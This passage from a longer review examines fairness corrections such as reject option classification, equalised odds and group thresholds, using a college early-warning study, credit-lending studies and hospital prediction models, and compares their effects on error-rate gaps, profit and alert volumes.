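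A very small group probably made things worse. McConvey and colleagues set the method to keep the gap in true positive rates within 5 points if possible. The gap between women and men was already within that limit, but a third category, for students whose gender was unknown or who were neither female nor male, was about 30 points behind women. If the limit covered all three categories, a few misclassified students in a group of about 40 caused the method to reclassify more than 4,800 people. The results for age fit this explanation, because the age gaps were already within 5 points and the method changed nothing.

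For residency, the method could meet the 5-point limit only by predicting that every student would fail, so McConvey and colleagues relaxed the limit to 10 points. They suggest that differences in base rates make strict limits infeasible. But reject option classification, with the right settings, reduced the same gap to 0.9 points.

### Helping the wrong group

In their main test of reject option classification, McConvey and colleagues had their code treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. For residency, this was international students, who already had a higher positive rate than domestic students. With θ set to 0.6, the code lowered the threshold for international students to 0.4 and raised it for domestic students to 0.6.

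The positive rate rose from 91.6% to 92.1% for international students and fell from 75.6% to 71.3% for domestic students. The gap grew from 16 points to almost 21. About 1,050 domestic students joined the advisers' list and about 90 international students dropped off it.

The individual bias detector's code also wrongly treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, and it changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Their false positive rate rose from 56.3% to 77.3%, which implies that roughly 580 of those 706 students were in fact struggling. McConvey and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds and got the same result each time, because the group sizes never changed.

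McConvey and colleagues then ran both methods again, this time treating the group with the lowest positive rate as disadvantaged. The bias detector changed no predictions, and they conclude that their version of it can work only on a numerical minority.

Reject option classification did much better. All three gaps between domestic and international students narrowed:

| Gap between domestic and international students | Before | After |
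|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed | 16.0 points | 8.7 points |
| True positive rate | 6.0 points | 0.9 points |
| False positive rate | 12.5 points | 3.7 points |

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.6%, and the advisers' list became slightly shorter. Based on the published rates, the system would miss about 280 fewer struggling international students but about 510 more struggling domestic students. Still, this is the best result in the study, and it required no more access to the model than the failed version did.

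McConvey and colleagues argue that institutions can't detect or correct this kind of mistake because of the conditions under which they procure systems. That seems too strong, since the researchers found the mistake by comparing positive rates across groups, which any college with scores and group labels can do. A college is more likely to miss the mistake if a vendor or consultant supplies the code and nobody checks how the code selects the disadvantaged group.

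Comparing positive rates is also not enough to choose the disadvantaged group. Before the correction, domestic students were worse off if the main harm is being wrongly labelled as at risk, because they had the lower true positive rate, but international students were worse off if the main harm is missing out on help. A college more concerned about missed help would be right to name international students as disadvantaged, but it would then have to treat contact from an adviser as the favourable decision, which reverses the direction of the correction. McConvey and colleagues accept that neither group size nor positive rate is enough to identify the disadvantaged group, and they recommend deciding with students and staff.

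### A group of 42 students

The third gender category combined students with non-binary identities, students who declined to answer and students with missing data. It had only 42 students in the test set, and the published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded and 24 didn't.

The replica correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18, a true positive rate of 66.7% (95% confidence interval 43% to 88%). Even the top of that range is below the rates for women (96.6%) and men (93.1%), so there is good evidence of a disparity but not of its size.

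Reject option classification correctly classed this group as disadvantaged, because it was the smallest and had the lowest positive rate. The correction spared one additional successful student from being flagged but caused the system to miss three additional struggling students. The higher threshold for everyone else added about 1,680 women and men to the advisers' list. Decoupled classifiers and the bias detector changed nothing for the group.

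Access to the vendor's model wouldn't have solved this problem. Even with 15 years of records, the college had only 154 students in the category, and they had little in common apart from how the college recorded them. More detailed records might show which of them are being poorly served, but would also split the group into even smaller ones.

### What limited access does explain

Limited access clearly affected the bias detector, because McConvey and colleagues had to query a surrogate instead of the replica.

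More importantly, a college that can't change the features or the training has little prospect of improving the predictions, and can only redistribute the mistakes. Before any fairness method was applied, the replica missed nearly half of the students who went on to struggle. The college also can't tell whether the model underestimates one group because of a particular feature.

Advising capacity is a separate limit. About 11,100 students in the test set didn't succeed, but the original list had room for only about 7,400. Even a perfect model would therefore have left a third of them without contact. McConvey and colleagues recommend planning for fairness and advising resources together.

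These findings come from one college and a simulated vendor, and McConvey and colleagues don't expect the exact error rates to recur elsewhere. The outcome data are also flawed, because the college counts a student who transfers to another institution as unsuccessful, and some students may have succeeded only because an earlier warning system got them help. The warnings about group size, targets and very small groups should apply more widely, because they don't depend on the particular model.

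### Contract terms that would give buyers more access

A buyer could negotiate for more information, but vendors often resist. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities. Vendors had often refused to share their models and training data, and employees also described refusals to report accuracy by demographic group. In one city, an IT director cancelled a purchase after the vendor called basic performance figures proprietary. She could cancel it because city policy required a review of every AI system. Reviewers in some other cities could not cancel purchases, and the purchases went ahead.

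Better standard terms would not cover every purchase. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often bought AI tools without negotiating a contract, because the price was below a set limit or they adopted another government's agreement.

Voluntary disclosure has produced little of the information a fairness check needs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had completed for a coalition of US state and local governments. Many vendors used the form to advertise. Twenty-two forms gave little or no relevant information about training data, and 21 contained no performance results.

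The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) go further. They would require a supplier to document the system's accuracy for specific groups, cooperate with an annual audit and, unless the parties agreed otherwise, hand over its data sets on request. Optional clauses cover access to the source code and the right to use the supplier's data to develop the system further, which could let a buyer pay someone else to retrain it. Public bodies don't have to use any of these terms. A lighter version covers systems that are not high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticised that version for having no default terms on audits, apparently before the 2025 update.

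The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian federal institutions to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems when needed for an audit or investigation, and the right to bring in outside auditors. They must also have processes for testing the data and the model for bias before a system goes into use.

The directive doesn't cover provincial colleges such as the one in the study. Since January 2025, Ontario has had the power to regulate how public bodies use AI, according to the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026). But the first regulations under that law, filed in March 2026, dealt with cyber security and young people's use of digital technology. None addressed AI, according to Hicks Morley's *Human Resources Legislative Update* (2026).

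## What do these methods cost in lending?

For a lender, the main cost of a fairness criterion is lost profit. Hardt and colleagues estimated that cost using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Researchers usually call these scores the FICO data, after the best-known brand of credit score. They range from 300 to 850 and cover four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. Anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter.

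The imagined lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of repaying, so one default costs it as much as 4.6 repaid loans earn. Hardt and colleagues based the 82% on a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for loans on the best terms, at which 18% of people default on some debt. They compared each rule with the most profitable one, which already uses a separate threshold for each race.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Loss compared with one threshold for all |
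|---|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% | – |
| One threshold for all (race-blind) | 99.3% | – |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% | 19.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 29.7% |

The last column is the relevant one for a lender that now uses a single threshold. Such a lender earns almost the maximum but approves a much smaller share of black repayers than of white or Asian ones, a gap that demographic parity reverses.

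Equalised odds costs more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white people, and the lender is not allowed to use that extra accuracy. The lender also lends more cautiously under equalised odds, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

Economists have challenged Hardt and colleagues' view that this cost encourages better predictions. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) cites a 2022 model by Fu and others in which such fairness requirements make firms invest less in accuracy, which can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

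The percentages rank the criteria on these data, but they don't predict what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account, not just on a new loan, because the higher rate shows the differences between criteria more clearly. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%. They also calculated thresholds and profits from the same data, so the percentages don't include any loss from applying the thresholds to a new sample.

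### Why accuracy is a poor guide to cost

Accuracy counts approving a defaulter and rejecting a repayer as equal errors. Suppose again that the example lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 6 on each default. A threshold of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy, 72.25%, but it approves 360 defaulters along with 1,040 repayers, for a loss of 1,120 units. Approving only applicants who score 0.9 lowers accuracy to 62.25% but earns 180 units.

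Accuracy also does not account for loan size, the interest rate or how much the lender recovers after a default. In the mortgage data that Fang and colleagues used, the average balance was about $223,000 for men and $193,000 for women. A lender that approved more women and fewer men could therefore lose revenue even if the same number of borrowers repaid. Their model was 71.9% accurate, but approving everyone would have been 93% accurate because 93% of the borrowers repaid.

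Fang and colleagues instead report a risk-adjusted return:

(interest revenue − expected loss) / unexpected loss

Unexpected loss measures how far losses could exceed the average in a bad year. Two sets of loans chosen with the same accuracy can differ widely on this measure. Profit measures only the lender's outcome and leaves out what a creditworthy person loses when refused a loan.

### Eight methods on seven datasets

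The most detailed comparison based on profit is by Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*. They tested eight fairness methods on seven sets of credit records, which had between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants each, and treated people under 25 as the protected group. They combined each pre-processing and post-processing method with four ordinary models: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. The three in-processing methods trained their own models.

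In their profit formula, a repaid loan earns 26.64% of the amount lent. After a default, the lender has a 55% chance of losing nothing, a 10% chance of losing the whole loan, and a 35% chance of losing part of it, half on average. The expected loss after a default is therefore 0.10 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 27.5% of the loan, about the same as the gain from a repaid one.

Their measure of separation, which this section calls the error-rate gap, averages the gaps in true and false positive rates:

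½ |(FPR(young) − FPR(older)) + (TPR(young) − TPR(older))|

The results below are average changes compared with models that had no fairness method. A negative change in a gap means that it narrowed.

| Method | Stage | Profit | Gap in approval rates | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Pre-processing | −23.0% | −66.0% | −61.2% |
| Disparate impact remover | Pre-processing | −10.6% | −5.3% | −4.5% |
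| Prejudice remover | In-processing | −4.3% | −11.5% | −9.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | In-processing | −13.9% | −9.4% | −3.0% |
| Meta fair algorithm | In-processing | −7.3% | +7.5% | +20.9% |
| Reject option classification | Post-processing | −30.7% | −74.8% | −74.6% |
| Equalised odds | Post-processing | −59.7% | −25.8% | +11.1% |
| Platt scaling by group | Post-processing | −27.0% | +85.3% | +108.5% |

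Reject option classification narrowed both gaps the most, but at a high cost. Hardt and colleagues' equalised odds method cost almost twice as much and widened the gap it was meant to close. Platt scaling recalibrates the scores separately for each group, so it was unlikely to equalise approval or error rates. The prejudice remover, which penalises a model during training when its predictions depend on group, cost the least of the eight methods but achieved little.

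These averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Default rate | Under 25 | Change in profit, reject option classification | Error-rate gap with no method | Gap after reject option classification | Gap after equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30% | 19% | −48% | 19.8 | 8.8 | 14.8 |
| Bene (Benelux) | 33% | 12% | −24% | 27.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Taiwan | 23% | 14% | −20% | 8.7 | 3.3 | 19.2 |
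| UK | 4% | 20% | +1% | 21.4 | 2.2 | 20.4 |
| PAKDD | 26% | 11% | −42% | 40.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| GMSC | 7% | 2% | −4% | 14.3 | 5.3 | 28.1 |
| Homecredit | 8% | 4% | −5% | 24.4 | 2.1 | 24.8 |

Reject option classification narrowed the error-rate gap on all seven datasets. It reduced profit by at least a fifth on the four where more than 20% of borrowers defaulted, and by less than 5% on the three where defaults were rare. The pattern makes sense because lending to people with uncertain scores loses less money when few of them default, but seven datasets are too few to confirm it.

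The seven losses average about 20%, which is lower than the published average of 30.7%. The published figure combines percentages from 140 separate runs, and a run that started with little profit can show a very large percentage loss. A lender would learn more from the result for the dataset most like its own business than from either average.

The prejudice remover's low cost also needs careful interpretation. Based on average profits for each dataset, it earned more than the ordinary models on five of the seven. A fairness penalty alone can't explain this. The method comes with its own model, while the benchmark averages four models of varying quality. The prejudice remover narrowed the error-rate gap on only three datasets.

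Kozodoi and colleagues also chose each method's settings for profit. The prejudice remover could therefore end up with a light penalty, whereas reject option classification had to stay within a fairness limit of 10, 20 or 30 percentage points. The prejudice remover gave up little profit and improved fairness only a little, while reject option classification gave up more profit and improved fairness much more. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would lose less profit at the same gap.

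Across all the methods, the gaps in approval rates and error rates rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A lender that starts with large gaps can usually narrow both, even though equal approval rates and equal error rates conflict in theory when base rates differ.

### How a correction can widen the gap it targets

Equalised odds widened the error-rate gap on three of the seven datasets. Its thresholds are supposed to close that gap, but they do so only on the cases used to choose them. Kozodoi and colleagues chose the thresholds on one-fifth of the training data, or 12% of each dataset, and tested them on a separate 40%.

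In the German data, 12% is 120 people, of whom about 23 would be under 25. At the overall default rate, about seven of those 23 would default. If the true false positive rate were 40%, an estimate from seven defaulters would have a standard error of 19 percentage points. Thresholds that match the groups perfectly in such a sample could easily produce a larger gap on new cases than the original one.

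Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because the method narrowed the gap on the German data but more than doubled it on the much larger Taiwanese dataset. The sample used to choose the correction for the Taiwanese data would have included about 90 young defaulters, and the result is an average over many runs.

Another possible cause is a change of cut-off after the correction. All eight methods ended up with nearly the same approval rate on each dataset, for example between 55.7% and 55.9% on GMSC, which suggests that a common rule determined the final number of approvals. Thresholds that equalise error rates at one level of lending generally don't do so at another. A lender that adjusts its thresholds for fairness and later tightens credit would therefore need to choose them again.

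Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders should avoid the equalised odds method. Their results justify testing the method on new cases before relying on it, but other studies have had better results.

### The cost of a partial correction

Lenders can also narrow an error-rate gap without closing it. For each dataset, Kozodoi and colleagues plotted the profit and error-rate gap of every model they had trained and kept those that no other model beat on both. Bringing the gap below 20 percentage points reduced profit by 4.9% on average compared with the most profitable model, a loss of less than one cent per euro lent. Removing the gap entirely reduced profit by more than 35%.

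The steep rise in cost fits the theory of group thresholds. A lender that starts at its most profitable thresholds can move them slightly at almost no cost, because it changes decisions only for people on whom it roughly breaks even. The further it moves them, the more it loses on each additional person.

The 4.9% is probably optimistic, because Kozodoi and colleagues picked the best models by their results on the test data, which a lender choosing a model in advance could not do. The 20-point limit is also loose, since the average gap on three of the seven datasets was already below it without any fairness method.

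A gap of zero on this measure doesn't guarantee equalised odds either, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

### Do other credit studies confirm the ranking?

Other studies agree that reject option classification narrows gaps effectively, but they differ on how much it costs and which method is best overall. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022) compared 12 methods on the German data and on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, again with people under 25 as the protected group. In the table, a negative gap means the lender approved a smaller share of young applicants than of older ones.

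| Method | Romanian loans: approval gap | Romanian loans: profit | German credit: approval gap | German credit: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −59.1 points | 0.321 | −25.6 points | 0.157 |
| Reweighing | −12.7 points | 0.319 | −14.0 points | 0.160 |
| Adversarial debiasing | −12.8 points | 0.289 | −0.3 points | 0.076 |
| Reject option classification | −1.0 points | 0.313 | −4.0 points | 0.119 |
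| Calibrated equalised odds | +2.9 points | 0.279 | −47.4 points | 0.043 |

On the Romanian loans, reject option classification almost closed a very large approval gap and reduced the profit figure by only 2.5%. The prejudice remover, which cost the least in the earlier comparison, did no better on these loans than approving everyone.

Error rates still differed by age after the correction equalized approval rates. The published gaps imply that the false positive rate on the Romanian loans, meaning the share of would-be defaulters who were approved, was about 28 percentage points higher for young applicants than for older ones.

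Combining methods from two stages has given mixed results. In *The more the merrier*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) paired methods from different stages, drawn from the same eight, and tested them on simulated data and the German records. Some pairs were more accurate than either method alone. On the German records, for example, the prejudice remover was 61% accurate and reject option classification 64%, but together they reached 67%.

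Other pairs did much worse than either method alone. The prejudice remover followed by Platt scaling cut the error-rate gap to 3 points but was only 37% accurate. With age as the protected attribute, the most accurate combination reached 70%, which a lender could match by approving everyone, since 30% of the borrowers defaulted. Without a measure of profit, it's hard to tell whether any of these combinations would be useful to a lender.

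Pérez-Peralta and colleagues do support one part of the earlier ranking. On the German data, the combinations with the largest error-rate gaps mostly included equalised odds. They also found that a lender could narrow the gap by about a third while losing less than 2% of accuracy, which agrees with the finding that partial corrections sacrifice little.

Equalised odds did better in tests outside credit. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests fairness methods on models trained with artificial records generated to protect real people's privacy. Reject option classification gave the most consistent corrections, as in the credit studies, but equalised odds was also among the most reliable methods. Results for calibrated equalised odds varied the most.

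In the simulation in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), leaving the group label out of the model gave the best combined score for profit and fairness under every weighting, from 0.80 when fairness counted for 70% to 0.97 when profit counted for 90%. In the FICO data, the race-blind threshold did similarly well on profit but left most of the gap in true positive rates, so a high combined score may depend more on how the score is calculated than on how fair the policy is.

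Fairness can also be achieved with little loss of accuracy. When Fang and colleagues trained mortgage models to meet equalised odds for women and men, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 71.1%. But 93.1% of the women and 93.2% of the men had repaid, and their credit scores were about the same, so there was little to correct. This result doesn't show how much accuracy would fall for groups whose repayment rates differ.

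### Why the percentages are not comparable

The three studies that report profit differ in what they count as profit, what they compare it with and how much they assume a default costs.

| Study | Cost of a default, relative to the gain from a repaid loan | What the profit figure covers | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | 4.6 | The whole population | Best threshold for each race |
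| Kozodoi and colleagues | 1.0 | All applicants, minus interest missed by refusing repayers | Average of four ordinary models |
| Moldovan | 2.6 | Apparently, each approved loan | Logistic regression |

The percentage of profit lost depends on the starting point from which profit is measured. Suppose a default costs the example lender as much as a repaid loan earns. With a single threshold of 0.5, its profit is 680. If it lowers B's threshold to 0.4 to achieve demographic parity, its profit falls to 660, a loss of 2.9%. But the lender would earn 470 by approving everyone. Measured as an improvement over that policy, profit falls from 210 to 190, so the same loss of 20 is 9.5%.

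Kozodoi and colleagues describe refusing everyone as their zero point, but under their formula it scores below zero, because the formula also subtracts the interest a lender misses when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Subtracting this interest makes profit smaller than it would be in a lender's accounts and tends to make percentage losses look larger.

The Romanian figures make sense only as profit per approved loan, so they don't account for how many loans the lender makes. A lender that approved every repayer and no defaulter would earn 0.321 per applicant. The ordinary model reportedly earned exactly that, even though its balanced accuracy was 77.6%.

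Reject option classification reduced profit per loan by 2.5% on the Romanian data and 24% on the German data, but counting the number of loans can change which loss is larger. A rough calculation from the published accuracy and profit suggests that the method reduced lending on the Romanian data, so total profit fell by about a tenth. On the German data, it seems to have increased lending, so total profit fell by only about 6%.

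The cost also depends on which group is protected. In the GMSC data, people under 25 are 2% of applicants, so even large changes to their threshold affect few loans. Equalising rates between racial groups could cost much more.

Selective labels also affect the studies based on past loans, which can't show how much a lender would gain or lose on the people a lower threshold would newly admit. Fang and colleagues, for instance, used only mortgages that lenders had granted, and treated borrowers with a high predicted risk as if they had been refused.

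### How a lower threshold can harm borrowers

The costs described so far fall on the lender, but borrowers can lose too. A default damages a person's credit record and makes the next loan harder to get. Demographic parity equalizes approval rates, which may mean lending to more people who can't repay. This is partly why Kozodoi and colleagues prefer equal error rates in lending.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a loan raises a borrower's credit score by c₊ if the borrower repays and changes it by c₋, a negative number, after a default. Refusal leaves the score unchanged. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change from getting a loan is

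c₊·p + c₋·(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than −c₋/(c₊ − c₋). If repaying adds 10 points and defaulting takes away 20, the borrower benefits on average only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

With those numbers, the average credit score in the example lender's group B would change as follows:

| Share of B approved | Lowest model score approved | Average change in credit score |
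|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +1.4 points |
| 40% | 0.7 | +1.6 points |
| 60% | 0.55 | +0.9 points |
| 80% | 0.45 | −0.4 points |
| 100% | 0.2 | −3.2 points |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises while the lender is adding people who will probably repay, then falls. They call a decline in the group's average score active harm. Relative harm means the group does worse than it would have under a lender that only maximised profit.

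If the lender loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it approves 60% of B without a fairness criterion, and the group's average rises by 0.9 points. Under demographic parity with an approval rate of 80%, the average falls by 0.4 points. The equal opportunity and equalised odds rules that gave B more loans would also lower the average, by about 0.2 and 0.3 points respectively.

The result is the opposite for a more cautious lender. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the lender initially approves only 20% of B. Approving 40% would raise the average gain from 1.4 to 1.6 points. Whether a lower threshold helps or harms therefore depends on how strict the lender was at the start and how far the criterion lowers the threshold.

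Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity (equal approval rates) and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some situations, demographic parity lowers the average when equal opportunity doesn't. A lender that only maximises profit can't lower a group's average score if every loan it finds profitable also raises the borrower's expected score. This condition is plausible when defaults are very expensive for lenders.

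The case for fairness criteria is stronger when a lender underestimates a group's ability to repay. If the lender treats applicants from group B as too risky when their true repayment chance is 0.7, lowering the threshold would admit people who gain from borrowing on average. Liu and colleagues find that such underestimates narrow the range of situations in which the criteria cause a decline.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender able to predict how loans affect later scores could directly maximise a group's average improvement while keeping profit above a set level. The cautious lender would then approve B's applicants who score 0.7, as long as its profit stayed above that level, but not those who score 0.55.

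### What later work adds

The results depend heavily on the assumed penalty for default, which is hard to measure. In their work on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues used the FICO data with equal gains and losses. If repaying added 10 points and defaulting subtracted 10, raising B's approval rate from 60% to 80% would reduce its average gain from 2.6 to 2.4 points. The group would still do worse than under the single threshold, but its average score would no longer fall.

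Liu and colleagues looked only one step ahead, partly because they expect changes in the economy to outweigh the effects of lending over longer periods. Simulations over several rounds suggest that equal approval rates at launch may not last. In an example from *FairSense* (2025), a lender meets demographic parity at first, but feedback gradually lowers one group's credit scores and the decisions become unfair again. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, the weaker group's scores barely rose over repeated lending cycles, whether or not the lender used a fairness method.

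Refusal may also do more harm than these models assume. Fang and colleagues measured how much refused applicants would have to change their income, debts or other circumstances to qualify. Women needed to change more than men, even when the model approved both at nearly the same rate. A training penalty cut this difference by more than half, with little change in expected losses and a modest fall in risk-adjusted return. A lender with only a vendor's scores couldn't use this penalty.

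Lower thresholds can increase a lender's later profits. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, consider an applicant at the lender's break-even point, whose first loan earns nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable, and if they default, the lender can refuse them next time at no further cost.

Suppose the cautious example lender approves someone whose chance of repaying is 6/7, its break-even point, and repaying raises that chance to 0.9. If a repaid loan counts as 1, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.9 − 6 × 0.1, or 0.3. The person has a 6/7 chance of reaching that next loan, so the first approval adds about 0.26 in expected later profit. The lender gives up this later profit when it refuses everyone just below break-even.

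Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, giving fairness very little or no weight is never the best choice once scores have changed. Some fairer rule does at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. This holds when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, which never requires refusing more people in the other group. If fairness instead means equalising the groups, the lender may refuse more people in the better-off group, so the result also requires that the gains on one group outweigh the losses on the other and that the worse-off group does not overtake the other. On the FICO data, small fairness weights were worse choices for a lender that counts only gains and losses on the loans it makes.

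These results compare losses only after scores have changed, so they omit the fairer rule's cost in the first round. That cost is small for people just below the break-even score but grows quickly as scores fall further.

A lender's later gain also doesn't prove that borrowers benefited. Under a measure based on accuracy, the lender can do better because some borrowers have defaulted and their lower scores make them easier to classify. Borrowers gain on average only if they are likely enough to repay that a loan raises their expected score. In the example with a 20-point penalty for default, their chance of repaying must be above two-thirds, while the cautious lender breaks even at 6/7. A loan to an applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying would raise the applicant's credit score by one point on average, but the lender would lose an average of 1.1, far more than it could expect to recover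 from a second loan.

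## What have studies found in health care and other settings?

In hospitals, a fairness correction can lead to missed patients and extra alerts, and almost all the evidence on its effects comes from past records. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022 and found none that had tested its method in a real clinical setting. Most of the studies reported that their method reduced bias, but only eight used post-processing, of which seven recalibrated scores and one used calibrated equalised odds. The review lists no study of group thresholds or reject option classification, so the direct evidence on both is recent.

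### Two hospital models in New York

NYC Health + Hospitals, the city's public hospital system, tried group thresholds and reject option classification on two models in its electronic medical record, one predicting acute asthma visits and the other unplanned readmissions. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' false negative rates by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. A false negative is a patient the model did not flag who later needed care. Equal false negative rates across groups amount to equal opportunity when being flagged is the favourable decision.

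The largest gaps were by race and ethnicity in the asthma model and by insurance in the readmission model, so the team corrected those. It counted a correction as successful if it met three criteria:

- Every subgroup's gap was below 5 percentage points.
- Accuracy fell by less than 10%.
- The number of alerts changed by less than 20%.

Threshold adjustment met all three criteria and reject option classification did not.

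Research papers rarely include a limit on alerts, but a clinic needs one because, like the Ontario college, it can follow up only a limited number of people. Accuracy is much less informative when the event is rare. If 10% of patients return to hospital, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate.

The team also found that existing open-source tools had sparse and outdated documentation, according to *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), a summary of a talk on the project from the health technology association HIMSS. The team wrote its own code in the programming language R and published it with a playbook for health systems with few resources.

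### Why reject option classification can fail such a test

Reject option classification divides patients into one disadvantaged group and everyone else. Suppose a model flags 60% of the white patients who will need care, 50% of the Hispanic patients and 40% of the black patients. A separate threshold for each group could bring all three rates to 50%. Reject option classification could lower the threshold for black patients, but it would apply a single higher threshold to white and Hispanic patients, whose rates would still differ by roughly 10 points.

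It can also change the number of alerts a great deal, depending on how an institution chooses the settings. AIF360's version looks for the highest balanced accuracy among the settings that meet its fairness limit. Imagine a model for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will return to hospital, and two possible thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 300 |
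| Returning patients flagged | 40 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Other patients flagged | 60 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.7% | 75% |

A search for balanced accuracy would choose the lower threshold. That would triple the alerts and reduce accuracy by more than 10% before the tool corrected any gap between groups.

Balanced accuracy is higher at the lower threshold because it gives the 100 returning patients as much total weight as the other 900. Let p be the share of patients who return and N the number of patients. Flagging one more person with an accurate score of s raises the true positive rate by s/(Np) on average, and the false positive rate by (1 − s)/(N(1 − p)). Balanced accuracy rises when the first increase is larger than the second, which happens when s is greater than p. The best threshold for balanced accuracy is therefore the base rate, here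 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary accuracy.

These are general weaknesses and may not have occurred in New York. A hospital could avoid the second by limiting the number of alerts when it chooses the settings.

### Seven methods on health data

Reject option classification did much better in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven post-processing methods. The study used four medical datasets, on diabetes, heart disease, depression and medical expenditure, as well as Adult, German credit, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset. Together these gave 17 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The researchers applied each method to logistic regression, XGBoost and a deep neural network, with five-fold cross-validation.

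They measured the gap in true positive rates and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Unlike AIF360's average odds difference, this average uses the absolute value of each gap.

| Method | How it works | Average result on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | Changes decisions near the cut-off by group | Much smaller gaps, little loss of performance |
| Population sensitivity-guided threshold adjustment | Sets the disadvantaged group's threshold so that its true positive rate matches the population's | Smaller gaps, little loss of performance |
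| Equalised odds | Sets group thresholds for both error rates | Much smaller gaps, larger loss of performance |
| GSTAR | Sets group thresholds from estimated score distributions | Much smaller gaps, larger loss of performance |
| Multiaccuracy boost | Corrects systematic errors without the group label | Smaller gaps, severe loss of performance on medical data |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Replaces some scores in one group | No change in the true positive gap, wider average gap |
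| FACT | Flips predictions to reach a chosen mix of errors | Wider gaps, large loss of performance |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the first two methods in the table offer the best balance. The choice of model mattered less than the data did. In simulated data, those two methods did best when the two outcomes were hard to tell apart, and GSTAR did best when the outcomes were easy to tell apart.

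The ranking of methods changed for medical datasets with a rare outcome and few people in the disadvantaged group. On these datasets, equalised odds and calibrated equalised odds were the methods that most often beat a simple benchmark that measures how much fairness an institution could gain by crudely altering the model's predictions. A hospital that chooses a method by its average performance across datasets can therefore choose the wrong one.

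Dang and colleagues set no limit on alerts, so their favourable result for reject option classification is compatible with the New York one. They used AIF360's version and found that balanced accuracy rose very slightly, while the F1 score fell. The F1 score combines the share of flagged patients who have the event and the share of patients with the event whom the model flags. In the example of 1,000 patients, moving to the lower threshold also raises balanced accuracy and lowers the F1 score from 40% to 37.5%. A method can do well on balanced accuracy and still produce far more alerts than a clinic can handle.

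### Side effects on other groups

Correcting for one attribute can widen gaps for another. When Dang and colleagues applied reject option classification to logistic regression models, the average error-rate gap for an attribute they had not targeted grew in 36% of cases. With population sensitivity-guided threshold adjustment, it grew in 18%. The gap in true positive rates grew less often, in 11% of cases with reject option classification and 10% with GSTAR.

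This happens because people belong to several groups at once. Suppose a hospital corrects a gap between women and men by flagging women with scores near the threshold and not flagging men with similar scores. If most of these women are white and most of these men are not, more white patients will get help and fewer patients from other groups will. Dang and colleagues found more of these side effects in the medical datasets, where belonging to one disadvantaged group more often went with not belonging to another.

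Correcting separately for every combination of attributes would avoid the problem in principle, but the groups would soon become too small to set reliable thresholds. A hospital can at least measure the gaps for every attribute it records, before and after correcting for one of them.

### Predicting who will leave opioid treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) compared group thresholds with methods from the other two stages. It used records of 366,825 outpatient opioid treatment episodes in the United States that ended between 2015 and 2019. The models predicted which patients would stop treatment early, so that a clinic could offer them reminders, counselling or help with transport.

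Before any correction, the share of patients whom the models wrongly flagged was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for black patients than for white patients. Actual dropout differed far less, with about 60% of black patients' episodes ending early, compared with 53% of white patients'.

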